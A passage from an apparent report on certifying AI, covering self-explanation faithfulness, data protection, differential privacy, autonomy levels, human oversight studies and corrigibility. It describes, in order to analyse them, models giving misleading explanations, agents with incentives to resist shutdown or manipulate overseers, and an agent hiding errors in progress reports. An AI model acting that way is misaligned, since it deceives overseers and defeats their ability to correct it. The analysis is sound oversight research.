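Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, however, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, with rates of about 6 to 9 per cent for the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car drive on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve. An assessor who trusted the explanation would have missed that the decision depended on sex. When the models predicted people's incomes, however,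 changes of race or sex did not make misleading explanations more likely, but changes of education did.

It is less clear whether the models have any special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes scored roughly nine-tenths as high as the originals, so an outsider could have guessed most of the useful content.

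Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. Earlier studies had asked models to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and treated success as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models. They also tested whether models could tell when someone had tampered with their internal states, and four models often confused tampering with a leading prompt. An assessor does not have to settle this dispute, because they can measure whether an explanation predicts behaviour without knowing how the model produced it.

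*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, partly because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, for two of their models, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have scored 78 and 91 per cent. The real scores were about 35 per cent, so random variation accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

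An assessor also cannot assume that a bigger model explains itself better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and found that the success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size in one family of open models, a weaker trend in another, and no clear trend among commercial models.

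#### Putting a model's internal states into words

A more ambitious method is to try to read a language model's activations directly. These are the long lists of numbers the model produces as it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activation accurately.

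The descriptions helped Anthropic's auditors investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished poem, rebuilt the activation and used the difference to alter the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

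However, the descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and training did not make these rarer. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24 per cent of claims about details were. In the paper's experiment on a small model, training started with deliberately false descriptions. By the end, 99.3 per cent of the claims were still implausible, yet the rebuilt activations were nearly as accurate as in the normal version, capturing 68 per cent of the variance compared with 70.

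Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be wrong about what an activation does even if the activation can be accurately rebuilt from it. Accurate rebuilding shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the right activation. Similarly, the nickname "Tiny" can identify a man who is two metres tall.

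*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods for describing a model's activations in words and found that a model given only the input text did as well or better on a common set of test questions. The methods may therefore have been describing the input more than the model's processing of it.

Assessors should test the explanations that an AI system gives for its decisions. If a bank's system attributes a refusal to low income, the assessor can raise the income in the file and see whether the decision changes, then restore it and change only the postcode. The assessor can then record on the certificate how often explanations predicted such changes correctly. The certificate should also include the rate of seriously misleading explanations, because an average can hide them. At a rate of 7 per cent, a bank that refused 10,000 people would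 seriously mislead about 700 of them.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, itself requires some transparency. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who had been refused a phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

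### Data protection, privacy and confidentiality

Lists of properties often use "data protection", "privacy" and "confidentiality" interchangeably. Data protection is a body of law about personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. It regulates why an organisation collects the data, how long it keeps them and what rights the person has. Privacy is people's interest in keeping parts of their lives from others. Confidentiality is the security goal that only authorised people can read the information, whatever it is about.

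A competitor might trick a factory's maintenance-scheduling AI system into revealing how heavily each machine is used and how often it produces faulty parts. This would be a failure of confidentiality and might expose a trade secret. But it would not violate anyone's privacy, and data protection law would not apply as long as the figures reveal nothing about a person. Cremers and colleagues nevertheless put such secrets in their data protection audit area, which is reasonable if the inspector knows that a GDPR compliance check will not cover them. If the competitor also has the shift roster, the fault rates may show which operator makes the most mistakes, which would make them personal data.

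Conversely, a hospital can store patient records securely and keep them confidential, yet still break data protection law by using them without a legal basis to train a system for targeting advertisements.

A trained model that reproduces personal data is a more difficult case. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on public web pages, one of which lists the home address of a woman who has since moved to escape a violent former partner. The page also lists her sister's address, and the chatbot repeats both when someone types the woman's name. Because the page was public, a confidentiality test might find nothing wrong. But the women have an obvious interest in privacy, and data protection law also applies and may entitle them to have the addresses erased. The developer can delete the page from the training data, but the model may keep producing the addresses until the developer retrains it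 or blocks the output. If the chatbot had learned the addresses from private emails, it would have breached confidentiality too.

Removing names from the data may not prevent such problems. Cremers and colleagues report that typing patterns can be used to re-identify people with about 95 per cent reliability. Someone who obtained a database linking these patterns to names could then identify the author of a keystroke log. Cremers and colleagues therefore ask for an analysis of how anonymised data might be linked to other information.

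The white paper requires AI applications to access personal data only with the owner's consent. This is stricter than the GDPR, in which consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data. An employer, for example, can process salary data because tax law requires it. A certifier who applied the white paper literally would reject lawful payroll software.

### When a model counts as anonymous

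The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong interest in their models counting as anonymous. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and turns them into statistical relationships. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, although the GDPR may still cover a chatbot's outputs.

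The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must assess each one. A model counts as anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide information about particular people, such as one that imitates a certain person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

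This gives an assessor a definition and suggests which attacks to try. The Board mentions attempts to make a model repeat its training data, to reconstruct individual records and to work out whether a given person's data were used. It also expects the developer to document how it selected the data and reduced the risk. If the documents do not support the claim of anonymity, a regulator may conclude that the developer has not met its duty of accountability.

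But the Board sets no number for "insignificant", and an average could be misleading. A model that reveals the addresses of five people out of 100 million has a tiny average leak, even though those five are fully exposed. The same model may also pass while a company keeps it on an internal server but fail once the company publishes it, because many more people can then attack it with better tools.

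### What differential privacy guarantees

Attack tests have the same weakness as security tests, because a better attack may appear later. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced in 2006, offers a mathematical limit that holds against any attack. It adds enough randomness that the result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data were included.

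Suppose, for example, that a survey asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each person privately tosses a coin before answering. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says so with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore only three times as likely from the first person as from the second, so nobody can be sure of an individual's true answer. The researcher can still estimate the share of true yeses in a large group, because the amount of noise is known.

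In general, let *M* be a procedure that turns a dataset into a result, such as a trained model. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only by including or leaving out one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

A smaller value of the parameter ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result can multiply an attacker's odds that a person is in the data by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds can therefore reach a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

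| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Cap on certainty, starting from 50% | Cap on certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

Two developers could both truthfully call their models "differentially private" even if one model had an ε of 1 and the other an ε of 8. The second guarantee would not rule out an attacker becoming almost certain that a particular patient was in a hospital's dataset. A certificate that gives the label without the value of ε is therefore of little use.

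Stating ε is not enough, because the guarantee may protect a single record instead of a whole person. If a patient has eight records and each is protected with an ε of 1, the guarantee for the patient may be as weak as an ε of 8. The guarantee can weaken in the same way if a hospital releases eight models trained on the same data. Many systems also use a looser definition that adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. A procedure that published each person's full record with a probability of one in 1,000 would satisfy this definition with a δ of 0.001, and with a million patients it would expose about 1,000 of them. The certificate should state ε, δ, the unit protected (such as a record or a person), and how many releases the figures cover.

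The value of ε is an upper limit on leakage, and real attacks may fall far short of it, so a large ε does not prove that there is a leak. Attack tests can disprove a claimed ε but cannot confirm it, so an assessor has to examine the training procedure and its code.

Differential privacy also does not prevent some harms. If a model trained on medical records shows that smokers have more heart disease, an insurer can use this against a smoker who was never in the data. Differential privacy also does not show whether the hospital was allowed to use the records.

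### Certification under the GDPR

Data protection already has a certification system. Article 42 of the GDPR provides for voluntary certificates showing that an organisation's processing of personal data complies with the regulation. A national regulator or the European Data Protection Board approves the criteria. The regulator or an accredited certification body assesses the applicant, issues a certificate for up to three years, and must withdraw it if the applicant no longer meets the criteria. In 2022 the Board approved the first EU-wide criteria, for a scheme called Europrivacy.

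The legal benefit of certification is modest. Organisations can use a certificate as one element in demonstrating compliance, and regulators take it into account when they decide on fines. However, certification does not reduce an organisation's responsibility to comply and, unlike a harmonised standard under the AI Act, it creates no presumption of conformity.

Article 42 covers AI only in part, because certification applies to processing operations, meaning things an organisation does with personal data. The bank's use of a model to score applicants would qualify, as would a developer's use of customer records to train the model, but the finished model by itself would not. If the developer had its training certified, the bank could not rely on that certificate for its own scoring, which has a different purpose and involves different people. The factory's maintenance system would fall outside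 Article 42 if it processed only machine data. A certificate for the bank's scoring would also be poor evidence that the scores predict who repays.

Cremers and colleagues would limit the AI certifier to checking that the provider has analysed and documented the risks to personal data and the measures against them. The organisation's data protection officer would then use this material to investigate and make the final decision. This avoids having two certifiers give conflicting verdicts on compliance with the same law, but it relies on an officer whom the organisation appoints. The GDPR forbids employers from telling these officers how to do their work or dismissing them for doing it, which gives them some independence, though less than an outside certifier should have.

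## Autonomy of the person and autonomy of the machine

In the Fraunhofer white paper, Cremers and colleagues define autonomy as a person's capacity for morally relevant self-determination, which includes the freedom to set goals and to choose the means of reaching them. Engineers use the same word for a machine's ability to operate without human involvement. A certificate that rated a system "high" for autonomy could therefore mean that the system leaves decisions to its users, or that it makes decisions without asking them.

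People who write about certification usually want to protect a person's autonomy and see a machine's autonomy as a source of risk, but many engineers see machine autonomy as a merit. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes broad agreement across three research communities that good AI systems must be safe, fair and independent of constant human oversight. For example, a driverless shuttle that needed someone's approval before braking would be dangerous.

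Personal autonomy and machine autonomy often conflict, because users do not make the decisions that a machine makes alone. But a self-driving car can give a blind passenger more control over her life, and a chatbot that only responds to messages can still manipulate its user. An assessor therefore has to examine the two properties separately.

### Whether machines choose only the means

Cremers and colleagues consider it misleading to call machines autonomous because, in their view, machines choose only the means to human goals. In EU law, however, the European Commission's *Article 3* describes an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

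The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that autonomy in the EU's AI Act means some independence from human involvement. Only systems that people control entirely by hand lack it. A legal commentary, Conventus Law's *EU*, objects that most computer programs, including Microsoft Word, run automatically once someone has written them. That is true, but the definition also requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, which excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Autonomy is therefore a low requirement that even a spam filter meets.

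AI agents make it harder to claim that people set all the goals. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine a user who asks an agent to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy. At the highest level of autonomy, the agent reads the literature, formulates its own research questions, finds data to answer them and changes its plan when it meets an obstacle.

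Cremers and colleagues could reply that the research questions are only means to the user's end. But the user may value as an end what the agent treats as a means. Suppose a man asks an agent to free up his evenings, and it cancels his weekly dinner with a friend. The agent cancelled the dinner as a means to free evenings, but the dinner may have been one of the reasons he wanted them.

The Commission also recognises "implicit objectives", which are unstated but can be inferred from a system's behaviour. They may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment, so they are not necessarily goals that anyone chose. The Fraunhofer position is still sound as a claim about responsibility, because an agent's subgoals do not excuse the people who built it or gave it the task. But it is out of date as a description of how agents behave, and an assessor who relied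 on it would have no reason to test which subgoals an agent adopts.

### What a person's autonomy requires of a system

Cremers and colleagues ask developers to state how much users might overtrust an application, become emotionally attached to it, or let it improperly steer their decisions. Users must be told about these risks and about their rights to intervene and complain. They must be able to withdraw consent, switch the application off, or choose an option between full use and none. Some of these requirements are much easier to test than others.

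| Requirement | What an assessor can test | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to refuse | Whether users can find and complete the steps, and what they lose by refusing | Whether refusal is a realistic choice |
| Ability to intervene | Whether a command takes effect, and how quickly | Which decisions users should be able to change |
| Ability to complain | Whether a complaint reaches someone who can change the result | What counts as an adequate answer |
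| No undue reliance | How often users follow wrong advice | How much reliance is reasonable |
| No manipulation | How often the system uses listed tactics in scripted conversations | Where persuasion becomes manipulation |

An assessor can test the functions that let people refuse, intervene and complain. A function can work and still be of little use, for example if job applicants can refuse an automated interview but must then wait three months for a human one.

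To test for undue reliance, the assessor can record a user's own answer, show them the system's answer and see whether they change their mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes such a measure, which counts the correct judgements people abandon because of wrong output. This method isolates the system's influence well but does not suit a navigation app, whose users seldom work out their own route first.

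Manipulation is harder to test because the same words can be honest or manipulative. "Most people your age regret not saving more" might be good advice from a budgeting tool but a sales tactic from one that earns commission on pensions.

### Companion chatbots

People talk to companion chatbots as they would to a friend or partner. Cremers and colleagues list emotional attachment as a risk, but it is much of what customers of these chatbots pay for. A rule against all emotional ties would ban the product, so a certifier would have to prohibit only excessive ones.

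Suppose two people each talk to a companion chatbot for three hours a day. One is a housebound widower with few visitors. The other is a student who has stopped answering her friends and has twice tried to cut down. Their usage logs could look identical. Asking them whether they are content may not reveal the difference either, because both might say yes, and the chatbot has had months to influence their answers.

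A certifier could instead hold the system to goals that users set before they became attached. The student might have asked for a limit of 30 minutes a day when she signed up, for example, and an assessor can use a test account to check whether the chatbot respects such a limit or coaxes the user to continue. Testers can also say goodbye in several hundred scripted conversations and count how often the chatbot tries to make the user feel guilty. These tests would catch crude manipulation, but they would miss a chatbot so agreeable that users find human company tiresome by comparison.

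Users must also notice that something is wrong before they can intervene or complain. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes users from overseers. In its example, a patient talks to a mental health chatbot while staff watch for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. Many users of companion chatbots would not accept strangers reading their conversations. But without an outside overseer, only the user supervises the chatbot, and the chatbot may be affecting the user's judgement.

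### Grading a machine's autonomy

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides, while the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
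| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and supplies things like passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can only switch the agent off |

On this view, a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Autonomy also differs from what Feng and colleagues call agency, the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but can do little damage if a calculator is its only tool.

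They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The certifier would then run its own private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, although renewal might be quick after a small change.

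Feng and colleagues suggest measuring the level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a threshold *T*. If it falls short, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then more help, until the agent reaches *T*. The help it needed determines its level.

This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but the certificate is supposed to limit how far the agent acts without its user. An incompetent agent that deletes files without asking would get a low level because it needs a lot of help. The level also depends on *T*. An agent that completes 70 per cent of tasks alone and 85 per cent with approvals would be at level 5 if *T* were 65 per cent and at level 4 if it were 80. A certifier could instead give the agent tasks that involve consequential actions, have the user stay silent, and count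 how often the agent goes ahead anyway.

Other scales can rate the same kind of system differently. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers have based levels on task performance, on the agent's role or on the user's role. It gives digital companions as an example of level 3, whereas a companion that speaks only when spoken to would be close to level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A buyer could not tell from either level how strongly the companion influences its user. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy, and warns that without gradations, regulators may apply identical rules to very different agents.

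The difference between levels 4 and 5 also depends on how carefully people approve an agent's actions. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act addresses machine autonomy through human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider may build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

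The system must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

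A deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

Otherwise, Article 14 does not specify how closely people must be involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who handles exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The next section covers corrigibility, which concerns whether the system itself lets people interrupt it.

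Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for placing the duty concerning automation bias mainly on the provider. The causes of the bias include the context in which people work, which the deployer largely controls. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but cannot stop a deployer from giving each overseer 300 cases a day.

### Whether overseers catch errors

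In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

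In 65 of these 71 failures, participants did more than the compulsory check, but their extra checks were often too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a bill. A participant could expose this mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance was zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not realise what it meant.

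Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. With the existing display, 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. A redesigned display helped people find errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident in the agent than people using the old one.

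Overseers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Automation bias rates were only 9.0 and 3.9 per cent in the two groups, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

Results in medicine vary too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a clinical trial, found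 no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessments and those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it does not show that they would have caught its errors.

The largest of these experiments concerns discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either with no AI, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

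Participants followed the two systems equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair system removed this preference, and the generic one turned it into a preference for men. But participants did not follow either system blindly. They overrode the fair one to suit their own preferences, which left the bias over nationality in place. The jobs and loans were part of an online game with small payments, so the size of the effect may differ in a real company. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work.

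### Certifying that oversight works

An assessor can easily confirm that a stop button works and that someone is assigned to press it, but the experiments suggest that this is weak evidence that anyone will notice when to press it. To find out, the assessor could plant known errors among ordinary cases and measure how many the overseers catch.

The assessor would also have to count how often overseers override correct outputs. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. An overseer who corrects 40 per cent of the errors removes 20. If the same person wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, that adds about 48 errors, leaving 78 instead of the original 50. Oversight would then do more harm than good, unless the errors it removes are much more serious than those it adds.

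The choice of planted errors strongly affects the result. Dissanayake and colleagues found that success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. People may also check more carefully when they know about the test. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, their success rate on hidden defects rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though practice may explain part of the increase.

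In some uses, assessors may not agree on what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an overseer in hiring has to protect candidates' fundamental rights and need not adopt the provider's statistical measure of fairness. If the overseer rejects the system's ranking because of anti-discrimination law, a test based on the provider's measure could wrongly count that decision as an error.

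How hard it is to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An assessor can check for this by comparing how long it takes to accept an output with how long it takes to override one. If accepting takes one click and overriding requires a written justification, the provider or deployer has made errors more likely to go uncorrected.

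A certificate issued to the provider can show how well one group of overseers handled a stated workload, but the deployer may employ less experienced people or give them less time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although the groups had only six and seven people. Deployers would therefore need to repeat the test with their own staff.

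They could also plant errors during normal work, which might keep overseers alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the result supports trying the method but not requiring it.

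## Corrigibility

An overseer who notices an error still has to stop or correct the system. Most software cannot resist this, but an AI agent that plans ahead might have a reason to resist, because it usually cannot finish its task after someone switches it off. A corrigible system would accept or assist the correction.

### The original definition

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions that a corrigible system must at least meet:

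1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even if it modifies itself or creates other agents, which must be corrigible too.

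A system that would resist correction if it could is not corrigible, however well its developers have restrained it. For example, if they only penalise deception, the system still gains by misleading them in ways the penalty does not cover.

Soares and colleagues studied a simple case in which an agent has a shutdown button and always picks the action with the highest expected value. Suppose the agent values finishing its job at 10. If it values being shut down at 4, it gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If it values shutdown at 15, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Setting the value at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working or to build one into the agents it creates. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

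### What switches and standards leave out

Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records to a new database, and a manager wants to stop it partway through. An off switch would end the agent's process, but not a copying job that the agent had passed to another program.

Corrigibility differs from obedience, which means following instructions. An agent that stopped whenever its manager told it to would be obedient, but it would not be corrigible if it had left errors out of its progress reports so that she would let it continue. A corrigible agent can also refuse some orders, such as an order to alter records to hide a fraud, and still let the manager shut it down.

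ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as the property that lets a controller, which can be a person or another external agent, intervene in a system's functioning. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and to accept and execute instructions that change that state. The database agent would meet both conditions if it displayed its progress and had a working pause command. ISO/IEC call a system "out of control" if it cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, for example because the connection has failed. This definition does not cover an agent that can execute an instruction but tries to prevent anyone from giving that instruction.

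User controllability in ISO/IEC 25059 emphasises the interface for exercising control, while TS 8200 focuses more on the underlying functions. Intervenability is the corresponding property for an operator who steps in to prevent harm.

Like the requirements for human control in the earlier lists, these terms do not cover what the system is disposed to do. But even an agent with no tendency to resist cannot be controlled while its network connection is down, so an assessor has to check both controllability and corrigibility.

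### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. It models a robot that wants what is best for a human but is unsure whether a certain action would be good for her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. A human who never errs would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, and the robot defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

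Now suppose the good outcome has probability 0.95 and the human errs one time in five.

- Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5.
- Deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4.

The system no longer has an incentive to defer, because the human would block too many good actions. At this probability, deferring is worthwhile only if she errs less than about 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent in the first case.

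Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to give a toddler travelling alone an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs it may hold and any pattern of human error.

But the robot can also be wrong about itself. If it believes the probability is 0.95 when it is really 0.6, it will act and lose 2 on average, whereas deferring to the same fallible human would have gained 3.2. The incentive to defer fails when a system is confident and mistaken, which is when people most need the switch. So if an assessor finds that a system defers because it is uncertain, they cannot assume that a more confident successor will also defer, especially since human overseers often miss errors.

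### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a formal definition of a property close to corrigibility. Let *H* = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, and *S* = 0 that the system and any agents it has created have shut down. Let *U* be the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level, and *U*ₛ₌₀ her utility if the system shuts down. The system's policy π, the rule by which it chooses its actions, is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

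- **Obedience:** P^π(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The system always shuts down on request. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests the human would not normally make.
- **Vigilance:** with probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever E^π[*U* | *x*] < E^π[*U*ₛ₌₀ | *x*], where *x* is the information she has. In other words, she asks whenever, as far as she can tell, continuing would be worse than stopping.
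- **Caution:** E^π[*U*ₛ₌₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does not leave her worse off than the neutral level on average.

Together these guarantee that E^π[*U*] ≥ 0, so the system does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the system to stop, and it does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which by caution is worth at least 0.

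Corrigibility requires a cautious system, not only an obedient one with a vigilant overseer. Without caution, a database agent could delete the old records before the new ones were complete, which would give its manager a good reason not to stop it. Even if she were watching closely and the agent would obey an order to stop, she would need it to finish the job.

The definition concerns behaviour, while Soares and colleagues also considered what a system attempts and has incentives to do. Carey and Everitt point out that behaviour is easier to test, because the assessor does not need access to the system's internals. But shutdown instructability depends on both the system and the particular human overseeing it. The database agent might have it with an attentive engineer but not with a distracted one, so a certificate would have to describe the overseer as well.

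The guarantee also allows some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would still prefer it to continue. The definition is also hard to implement directly, because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility, and a developer who could specify that utility would have much less need for a corrigible system.

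#### Putting deference first

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes an agent that can defer without being uncertain. It has five goals, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failing to wait. For example, if waiting added 100 points and acting without approval subtracted 100, deferring would score 107.4 and acting −91.5 in the second version of the game above. However, the agent must ask before every action, and busy people may start approving without looking.

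Nayebi proved that this agent is corrigible in a one-step game. In a multi-step game, the probability of a violation stays below a limit that depends on how accurately the agent has learned the goals. But corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. An agent that always waits for approval can do harm if its overseer approves harmful actions, and an agent that ignores its off switch can do good.

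Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, which limits what a certifier can promise. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular design is corrigible. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but it provides no assurance about later steps. Nayebi says that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

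### Should certification require corrigibility?

The main argument for requiring corrigibility is that developers make mistakes. Soares and colleagues thought that programmers were increasingly unlikely to specify complex goals perfectly at the first attempt, and that failure to produce corrigible agents was sufficient reason to abandon a project. Certifiers also make mistakes. They can withdraw a certificate when they discover an error, but this protects people only if someone can then take the system out of service.

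Requiring corrigibility of narrow systems would add little. As Soares and colleagues note, it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. It becomes difficult when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the button or manipulating people. A pedestrian detector does neither, so controllability is enough for it. A certifier could require corrigibility only of agents that can affect their own operation or influence the people who supervise them.

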